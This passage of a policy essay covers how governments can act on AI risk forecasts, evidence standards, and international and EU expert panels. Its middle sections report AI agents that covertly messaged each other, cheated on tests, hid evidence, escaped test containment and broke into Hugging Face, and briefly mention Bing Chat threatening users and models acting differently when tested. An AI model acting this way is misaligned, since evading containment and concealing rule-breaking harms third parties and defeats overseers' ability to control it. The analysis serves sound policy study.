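These two people's probability estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, yet they agree about two of the three measures. A debate over whose estimate is right would have made their disagreement look much wider.

The rule also shows what a minister should ask a panel. "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" is a poor question, because the answer doesn't apply to any particular decision. It would be better to name a precaution and ask each member three things:

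1. If we don't take this precaution, is the chance of the harm above 2%?
2. How much of the harm would the precaution prevent?
3. What finding would change your answer?

The words "if we don't take this precaution" matter because many forecasts already include a guess about what governments will do. In the institute's 2026 survey, some experts expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a government took such a low estimate as a reason not to make those rules, it would remove the reason the estimate was low. MIT avoided part of this problem by asking its experts for two sets of estimates, one with no additional precautions and one with practical, affordable ones. With the precautions, the number of risks estimated at above 10% fell from 18 to 5.

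The second question matters because people who are more worried about a disaster may value a particular measure less. Suppose the disaster would cause 100 units of harm and the measure costs 1 unit. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster but thinks the measure would prevent only a twentieth of the harm expects it to save 0.5 units. Someone who sees a 1% chance but thinks it would prevent nine-tenths of the harm expects it to save 0.9. They would vote differently on the probability, but neither thinks the measure is worth its cost.

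Deciding how much weight to give the predicted harm and the burden of precautions is mostly a political judgement, so the minister should make it. A panel can estimate how many weeks an outside test would take, but it has no special authority to decide how many weeks of delay are justified to save a life.

### Where the sum fails

The rule works best for losses that people can repair or compensate for. Human extinction would end any chance of learning from the mistake, and no obvious number describes how bad that would be. If the loss is a million units instead of 100, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.0002%. Almost any forecast would then justify almost any precaution, including precautions that conflict with each other. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but argues that analysts have ways to handle uncertainty other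 than asking for probabilities. One is to prefer measures that would do reasonably well whichever experts turned out to be right.

The rule also assumes that a government must act now or never, though it can often wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and a year of research would settle whether it is. With the same costs as before, acting now has an expected net gain of 1.5 units. Waiting lets the government take the precaution only if the danger proves real. If a real danger has a one-in-five chance of striking during that year, waiting is better, with an expected net gain of about 2.0 units. If that chance is one in two, waiting gains only about 1.2 units, less than acting now.

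But if the government waits for research that settles nothing and then acts anyway, its net gain in the one-in-five case falls from 1.5 to about 1.0. Waiting is worthwhile only if useful evidence is coming, which is what people disagree about in the evidence dilemma. Reversibility also matters, because a government can end a delay whenever it likes but can't recall a model that anyone has been free to download.

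The harm done by delay is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people an earlier release would have helped. The UN panel lists earlier detection of breast cancer and faster work on vaccines and antibiotic resistance among the benefits of AI. The harm from delay may also grow with the danger. In the institute's survey, rapid progress raised the median expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. If rapid progress also made each month of delay five times as harmful, the threshold for delay would also rise from 2% to 10%, and the case for delay would be no stronger than before.

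### How much proof to ask for

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about how good the evidence must be before a government relies on it. The argument became heated in California in 2024 over SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also worried about the bill's effect on American competitiveness. Newsom vetoed the bill and said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

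Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these and similar statements and argue that such a high standard of proof defeats itself. They say the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong, so other developers couldn't learn from it. If governments demand proof before they require disclosure, companies may keep that proof to themselves.

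A clean safety record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before the launch that destroyed it. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would get through nine flights about 39% of the time. The fact that a disaster has never happened is weak evidence that it won't, particularly when each new system is more capable than the last.

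They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and invite readers to tell such remarks apart from recent ones about AI. The resemblance is a good reason to check who is asking for delay and who pays them, but a poor reason to believe the warning. By 1965, large studies of smokers had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and nothing comparable exists for loss of control.

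Opponents of rules based on speculation have a serious case. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that from existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. A government that acts on such estimates could impose heavy costs to prevent an imagined danger, and it would have no way to discover the mistake. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to an estimate of 0.1% as much as to one of 20%, and a government that does nothing is still behaving as if the probability were below its threshold for acting.

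Casper and colleagues mainly criticized a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complained that its proposals were vague and that five of the seventeen had business interests that the article didn't disclose. In 2025 the two camps moved closer together. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote that policy should help to produce evidence as well as use it. They suggested that policymakers look for ways to speed up research where experts disagree about a risk.

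Newsom had asked for expert advice after his veto. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. Physicists could make that prediction from a well-tested theory of how the weapon works, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system would escape control. The report is more convincing on practical measures, such as publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers and reporting harmful incidents.

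Casper and colleagues had proposed 15 similar aims. They distinguish rules about process, which make companies investigate and disclose risks, from rules that limit what companies may build. Their opponents' strongest arguments concern the second type. This distinction makes sense under the decision threshold, because a rule that burdens companies little is justified at a much lower probability of harm than one that burdens them heavily. But it doesn't settle what evidence would justify a burdensome rule, and a government might collect reports for years without finding out.

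The dispute is also partly about who should bear the burden of proof. Casado wants proof of danger before new rules. When the UN panel published its report, Bengio said science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to the United Nations (2026). That is a demand for proof of safety, which science can't provide for most technologies. These disagreements haven't stopped people from working together. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all belonged to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

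### Whether expert panels understate danger

A minister who receives a panel's estimate may wonder whether to adjust it upwards or downwards. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists had tended to understate how fast the climate would change. They thought scientific values were the cause. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so a dramatic finding looks less scientific than a modest one and has to meet a higher standard.

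In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the available models couldn't represent it. The panel said so, but anyone who read only the range would in effect have counted that acceleration as zero. An AI panel could make the same mistake by leaving out a danger because its members can't put a number on it. The need for broad agreement adds to the problem. The 40 members of the UN's AI panel affirm broad agreement with its report, so a claim that a third of them disputed would be hard to include.

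AI panels may also overstate the risk. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to study the subject and to accept a seat on a panel about it. Developers have added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and a hurried reader can easily take this to mean that they found the models would help. A commenter on the 2023 exercise argued that a long theoretical argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. But those forecasters earned their records on questions about the next few months or years, where it is usually right to expect little change.

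Brysse and colleagues could look for understatement by comparing projections with later measurements, but nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe. Researchers can check a panel's short-term forecasts, such as when AI will pass a certain test, and this may show whether the panel tends to expect too much or too little progress. A panel's advice also depends on who its members are. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, so a panel of those leaders would give a minister very different advice. Without a record of outcomes, a minister has no good basis for adjusting a panel's estimate of the risk up or down, and would do better to ask how widely the members disagreed.

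### Publishing the spread of views

Structured elicitation, which volcanologists used in their later study of La Soufrière, can leave experts with different answers. An organiser defines an event so exactly that nobody can dispute afterwards whether it happened. Each expert then writes down an estimate and their reasons before hearing anyone else's. The experts read each other's reasons, discuss them and revise their estimates in private. For an advisory panel, the organiser should then publish all the estimates and reasons, with or without names.

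The whole spread of estimates matters because a panel that publishes only one average can make the minister's decision through its choice of formula. Suppose a panel's two members put the risk at 0.12% and 20%, and the threshold for government action is 2%. Adding the estimates and dividing by two gives about 10%, so the government should act. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the two estimates and takes the square root, because it is less sensitive to one very high answer. That gives about 1.5%, so the government should not act.

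Even observable events are hard to define exactly. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

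Careless wording can also make a forecast of expert opinion look like a forecast of AI progress. The panel's members had estimated what share of their colleagues would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The original question has the advantage that a later survey can settle it, but it measures what experts will think, which is not quite the same as what will happen.

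The UN panel has a mandate to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, so it could publish the range of expert views. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy* acknowledges that consensus will be hard to reach, but says it is valuable to agree on what remains uncertain. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* recommends measurements that can be repeated each year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether policies are working. If the panel asked experts the same questions every year, governments could see whether they were becoming more worried, and whether that included the sceptics.

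One drawback of publishing each expert's estimate is that a minister who wants to do nothing can always quote the lowest. Publishing the experts' reasons helps a little, because journalists can ask why the minister prefers that expert's argument to the others.

### Agreeing in advance what would trigger action

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on what would change their minds. Imagine a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25%. The sceptic thinks there is only a 2% chance that testers will find a model able to copy itself and resist being shut down, but would raise their estimate of the risk to 3% if that happened. The worried expert thinks there is an 80% chance of that finding, and would raise their estimate to 28%. After such a finding they would still be 25 points apart, and a study of whether their views had converged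 would find that they had not. But both estimates would now be above 2%, so both people would support a precaution with that threshold.

A government or company could agree in advance on a trigger, a finding that commits it to a particular action. Officials already use triggers for other dangers. According to The Global Observatory, the UN can intervene against hunger once food insecurity in a country passes a set level. The alert levels at Pinatubo had a similar purpose. An advantage of agreeing early is that nobody yet knows whose product or budget will suffer.

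Astronomers had agreed on when to warn governments about an asteroid years before they had to do so for 2024 YR4. The rules of the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, require astronomers to notify governments when an object more than 10 metres across has a chance of impact above 1%. A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The chance of impact passed 1% in late January 2025, and the network sent its notice on 29 January.

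By 18 February NASA's estimate had risen to 3.1%. Within a week it had fallen to well below 0.01%, and astronomers dismissed the danger to the Earth. Such estimates usually rise and then fall like this, even when nobody has made a mistake. Early observations leave a long stretch of space through which the asteroid might pass. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies within a stretch of 1.3 million kilometres, and every part is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. Better observations might shorten the stretch to 430,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. In most cases further observations eventually place the Earth outside the stretch, and the chance drops almost to zero.

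The response also required little of governments. The 1% rule required a notice and encouraged more observation, including with the James Webb Space Telescope. Emergency planning on the ground was to begin only at 10%, a level the asteroid never reached. Nobody had to evacuate or launch a spacecraft, so governments lost very little when the danger disappeared.

AI has no equivalent of the orbit calculation. Astronomers in different countries use the same laws of motion and the same published observations, and the European Space Agency's highest estimate of the chance of impact, 2.8%, was close to NASA's. New observations narrow the estimate in a way that everyone accepts. The asteroid also had a known date of possible impact, and observing it did not change its path. AI experts have no shared theory for converting a test result into a probability of catastrophe, and a model may behave differently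 when it detects that it is being tested. A rule that required action when the risk of losing control passed 1% would not settle whether to act, because experts would disagree about whether the risk had passed that level.

A trigger for AI therefore has to depend on something people can observe. In the water utilities case, the company and the government might agree that the company will delay the release if two independent laboratories can repeat the break-in. For loss of control, the trigger might be the finding about copying and shutdown from the 2023 exercise. The agreement should name who decides whether the trigger has been met, because a company facing an expensive delay will have reasons to doubt the test.

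It should also say when the precaution ends. Astronomers could stand down because their observations ruled out an impact, but a test that finds no dangerous ability can't rule one out. The delay over the water systems could end when both laboratories find that the break-in no longer works, or after six months unless ministers renew it. The worried group in 2023 said they would be less concerned if testers had still found no such abilities by 2030, so a trigger for relaxing a precaution might win some support from them too.

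Many AI companies have already published their own thresholds. The California report notes that these are supposed to lead to concrete safety measures, but that it is not yet clear whether the companies will keep their word. Even with a well-designed threshold, experts still disagree as much as before about the chance of catastrophe, and they can agree on a threshold most easily when the precaution it triggers is a small burden. For the most burdensome measures, such as stopping the training of larger models, the sceptics might ask for a finding so alarming that the worried experts would think it had come too late.

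## International panels on AI risk and the response to their reports

Governments are more likely to act on an agreed trigger if they trust whoever reports that a system has reached it. Two international expert groups now assess AI risks for governments, the group that writes the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both publish their findings, but neither can make a government or a company act. The UN panel issued a warning shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 and another afterwards, which gives some early evidence of what such warnings achieve.

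### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK government commissioned a report on the science of risks from advanced AI, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. It chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in early 2026. When asked at a session that February what had changed between the two editions, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work on their own for long periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

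Governments can comment on the report but don't control it. The UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. They advise Bengio, but *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that the UK's rules gave him full editorial control. Representatives can record a dissent, and Ireland's did so in the interim version, objecting to its "excessively negative" tone.

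Bengio doesn't have to negotiate each sentence with 30 governments, which saves a lot of time. But a government that supported commissioning the report has not committed itself to the findings, and a minister who dislikes the findings can dismiss them as Bengio's opinion.

Pouget and colleagues saw other limits in the interim version. It covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, although many governments care at least as much about the benefits. Most of the countries involved were rich. The writers could use only published sources, so they could not include unpublished results from companies' own tests.

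### The UN's scientific panel

The UN took longer to set up its panel because all its member states had a say. In 2023 the secretary-general, António Guterres, created an advisory body, which recommended the panel. Governments endorsed the idea in September 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain then led what The Global Observatory calls an arduous negotiation over the panel's terms. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325, which created the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. The EU's speaker welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

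That consensus ended over the appointment of members. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Guterres recommended 40. Most were AI experts, but they also included Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, who became co-chair with Bengio. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members (AP, 2026). Ukraine objected to the Russian member, whose links to a state-owned bank it saw as a possible conflict of interest.

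The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted for it, as did China and Russia. But OpenAI, Anthropic and several other leading developers are based in the United States, so the large majority doesn't mean that the government with the most power over frontier companies will listen to the panel.

The resolution restricts the panel to assessing non-military AI using existing research. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can also produce thematic briefs on its own initiative. It can update the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

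The panel also has a strong publication right. The UN's office for digital technologies coordinates its secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. But the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the UN can't review or approve the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel lacks two of the other design features, because it can't demand to see a company's internal tests and no government has a duty to respond to it.

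### Speed, legitimacy and dilution

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known scientific body of this kind, gives governments much more control. Scientists write its long reports, but government representatives must approve every line of the summary for policymakers.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment | Appoint the members | Approve the summary line by line |
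| Who has the final word | The chair | The panel | 195 member states, on the summary |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change |
| Usual interval | About a year | A year, with briefs in between | Five to seven years |

A government that has argued over a sentence and accepted it will find it hard to call it biased later. Pouget and colleagues credit the IPCC's approval process with helping governments build its findings directly into national and international policies. But the process causes delays, and governments weaken findings to reach agreement. Critics say this weakening makes the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. Pouget and colleagues think the danger of weakening is greatest when scientists have to estimate how likely an uncertain outcome is. Assessing the risk of losing control of AI requires such estimates.

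Delay would also do more harm in AI than in climate science. The UN panel cited two growth rates for the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete. At the slower rate, a doubling every seven months, that length would increase about 380-fold over a five-year cycle. The trend may not last that long, but a report that took five years would still describe systems that hardly anyone used.

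Pouget and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no single report could be fast, rigorous and politically legitimate at once, so they proposed two. The UN would produce a broad assessment every few years, which governments would help write, much as they do at the IPCC. A separate body, led by independent scientists, would publish a narrower annual assessment of the most advanced systems. The OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes might host it. The two groups could share some advisers and staff, but too close a connection would slow the scientists down.

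They advised against a technical, scientist-led process at the UN. They feared that the UN's need to cover many subjects would dilute what it said about risk, and that governments that hadn't helped write the result would feel no commitment to it. The UN later created a panel quite similar to this. Governments appoint its members but don't negotiate its text.

The panel has been faster than this argument might suggest. It published its first report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed it. It is harder to judge whether the panel's attention to catastrophic risk has been diluted. The report covered seven areas, including education, jobs, the environment and child safety, which left less room for catastrophic risk, but the panel's first thematic brief dealt only with loss of control. The right to issue briefs therefore offers some protection against dilution that Pouget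 and colleagues didn't discuss. Their concern about governments' commitment to the findings looks stronger, because governments have no wording of their own in the reports to defend.

Bengio's part in leading both assessments makes coordination easy, but a government that distrusts him has a reason to discount both.

### The July report and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its main warning, according to the panel's web page on the *Preliminary Report*, was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Delegates met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July.

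The panel handled the first two of the five steps from knowledge to action quite well. Its members noticed a danger and presented it to nearly every government within a week. But a minister who believed all of it would still not have known what to do, because the panel named no particular system, harm or deadline, and its mandate barred it from recommending a policy. Its main message was closer to a sign than to a warning. In the invented case of the water utilities, by contrast, the panel asked one company for a safeguard and the utilities for a repair.

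The Dialogue could not easily make up for this. The General Assembly created it for discussion and consensus-building, and officials had only five days to study the report and agree on new positions at home. A government that wants to respond formally to the first report may have to wait ten months for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, which will also receive the panel's next annual report.

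Since May, OpenAI's agents had been communicating with each other in ways the company had not intended. The panel had no way to learn of this much more specific danger, because it works from existing research and OpenAI itself had not yet understood what was happening.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents in separate tests found ways to leave each other messages and help each other finish. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

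In July some of the agents got out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI failed to detect it for days. Hugging Face's timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, and OpenAI confirmed five days later, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible.

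The damage Hugging Face disclosed was small. Scientific American reports that the agents reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that the company found no sign that they had altered its public models. The cause was more alarming, because no one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it would put much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning.

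### What the UN panel concluded

The UN panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack. Government representatives would have struggled to approve a text line by line in that time, especially if the United States had taken part. Most of the facts came from investigations others had already published, so the panel's main contribution was to interpret them.

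The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It found that the agents had worked together to cheat on the test and hide the evidence, a goal OpenAI had not given them. Network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and OpenAI's response had all failed at once. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's explanation of why better technology might not solve the problem. Greater capability reduces the errors a system makes out of ignorance, but it also makes a system with the wrong goal better at pursuing that goal.

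The panel concluded from this that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can stop more capable ones, and that current training methods can produce agents that break safety instructions and conceal it. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". He added that this was not an isolated case of misaligned goals.

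The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to think that future systems would stay controllable. It said that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that nobody had a reliable estimate. It explained that it used words such as "cheat" and "try" to describe the agents' behaviour, not to imply humanlike minds. Ministers need this separation between observed events and disputed forecasts, although readers can easily miss it in a headline about "unravelling" safeguards.

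Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misread the incident and that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces its rules. They would hold the company legally liable, which doesn't require a view on whether AI might one day cause a catastrophe.

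They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of what the agents thought. The panel noted that the agents had described their actions as unauthorised in their own text, according to Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), and it concluded that agents can break rules knowingly. If the text is only plausible output, "knowingly" goes too far, but logs of the agents' actions still show the break-in and the attempts at concealment.

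The argument for liability is strong because it would justify action even if every forecast of loss of control were wrong. It also fits the panel's account better than Tucker and colleagues suggest, since the panel described neglected cybersecurity as the default interpretation and discussed liability and insurance. But the panel pointed out that some losses may be too large for one company to pay. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

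If poor security was the main cause, properly isolated tests should largely solve the problem, but if it was training, isolation will help only until agents become good enough to defeat it. Other incidents don't yet show which was the main cause. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, but those tests also failed to contain the models.

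No government had agreed beforehand on how to respond to an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The worried and sceptical forecasters of 2023 had named a possible sign, a finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the attack did not quite match it. The argument about what the attack meant therefore began afterwards, when companies and campaigners already had positions to defend.

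### Reactions to the incident and to the panel

Much of the reaction came before the panel had published anything about the incident. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures from two other AI companies and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence", none of which the panel's later brief could have caused.

On the day the brief appeared, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an international call to keep frontier AI under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed it, according to Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), although many news reports said 22 countries. The signatories wanted compulsory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and joint reporting of serious incidents. They did not ask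 for a pause, according to Enikos' *AI*. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards and convene states when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

Those proposals overlap with the panel's brief, which reviewed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. But because there were so many leaders, they had presumably agreed on their text before 21 September, and the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards. The incident is much more likely than the brief to have prompted the call, unless the signatories had seen a draft of the brief. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Italy or Poland at the launch, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței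 artificiale „sub control uman"* (2026).

The brief clearly did prompt one response. Guterres issued a statement of support that evening and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. This may improve the panel's access to information, but it is the UN supporting a body it created.

Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, convened by France, which held the presidency that month. Bengio spoke alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The choice of speakers suggests that the incident shaped the meeting, but the panel had at least given the Council a speaker, Bengio, who didn't run an AI company.

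Bengio went further than the panel when he told ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent" and called for governments to license frontier AI. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy and had declined to predict a severe loss of control. Bengio was free to give his own opinion, as an honest expert might. But because he co-chairs the panel, listeners could mistake his alarming personal view for the judgement of its 40 experts, and the panel's opponents could use it as an excuse to call the panel a campaign. A similar problem arose at L'Aquila, where an official with two roles spread a reassurance that seemed to come from science.

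At the meeting, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the next day, and Axios reported that the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The Hugging Face attack is an obvious reason to want such a channel, but officials usually prepare summits long in advance and may have had other reasons. The panel is unlikely to have prompted the agreement, since the United States had objected to it and voted against appointing its members. If the channel works, it may still be the most useful result of the autumn, because it connects the two governments with the most power over frontier developers.

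In November, Frederick Humphries of Microsoft also warned the Security Council that attackers typically needed less than 24 hours to exploit a newly discovered security weakness. At about the same time, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution about the panel and the Dialogue, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and 42 according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*.

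Many of the draft's opponents still supported the panel, so the result does not show that support for it had collapsed since the 117–2 vote in February. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before proper discussion had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Russia and its co-sponsors wanted wider access to AI for developing countries and no monopoly by a few companies and states. In public, delegates argued about technology, trade and the UN's role, and hardly discussed whether anyone could control AI agents. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

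Guterres had promised in February that the panel would let every country discuss AI on an equal footing, whatever its technical capacity. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

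## AI advisers with a formal route into government

The UN's AI panel can publish its findings freely, but no government has to answer them. The EU's Scientific Panel, a similar group of experts, has more power. It can send the regulator a formal notice, called a qualified alert, that an AI model may be dangerous, and the regulator then has two weeks to decide whether to act. Britain and the United States rely mainly on experts whose warnings officials don't have to answer.

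### The EU's Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act created the panel to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the experts send alerts, help develop tests, advise on which models pose a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) and assist national authorities on request.

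Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) chose to fill all 60 places. Its list of members includes 11 people from outside these countries, among them two Americans, two Britons and one Chinese researcher.

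Members can't work for an AI provider during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They serve as individuals and must publish a declaration of their interests, including those of close relatives where relevant. People who used to work for an AI company may still join, which seems sensible because few outsiders have seen how these companies test their models. Industry has seats on a separate Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). This lets a company put its case to the Commission without voting on whether its own model is dangerous.

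Independence matters because officials consider whether the people giving a warning stand to gain from it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a reporter that industry figures who warn of human extinction might be doing so partly as marketing, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She couldn't dismiss the panel's warnings as marketing, although some of its members have built careers on AI risk.

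### When the panel can send an alert

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground requires no sign of harm. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk because of its abilities.

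Suspicion is a low standard of proof, but the alert must also set out the relevant facts and name a contact at the company that provides the model, so it has to concern a particular model. A panel that feared the water utilities break-in could easily meet these conditions, but one that expected some future system to escape human control would have no model or company to name. The panel would have to send the Commission a disputed forecast like this as ordinary advice.

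An alert needs votes from a simple majority of members, or 31 when all 60 places are full. Suppose each member votes for an alert if they put the chance of serious harm above 2%. If 25 members put it at 20% and the other 35 put it at 0.1%, the average estimate is about 8%, but the alert falls six votes short. Majority voting in effect follows the median member, so a large and very worried minority can't send an alert.

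That minority can still ask for evidence, because only 20 members, a third of the total, have to support a request that the Commission demand documents from a company. This is a good way to handle disagreement, since the documents may change some minds and supplying them costs a company much less than a delay to its model.

### From suspicion to measure

Suppose the panel in the water utilities case is the EU's, and the company plans to release its model in Europe in eight weeks. A member suspects the model can break into the utilities' control software and wants to see the company's own tests before the panel votes. Of the times in the table, only the two-week limits come from the regulation, and the others are assumptions.

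| Step | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The panel prepares a request for the company's test results | 20 members | 1 week |
| The AI Office considers the request | AI Office | Up to 2 weeks |
| The company answers | Commission sets the deadline | 2 weeks |
| The panel writes the alert and votes on it | 31 members | 1 week |
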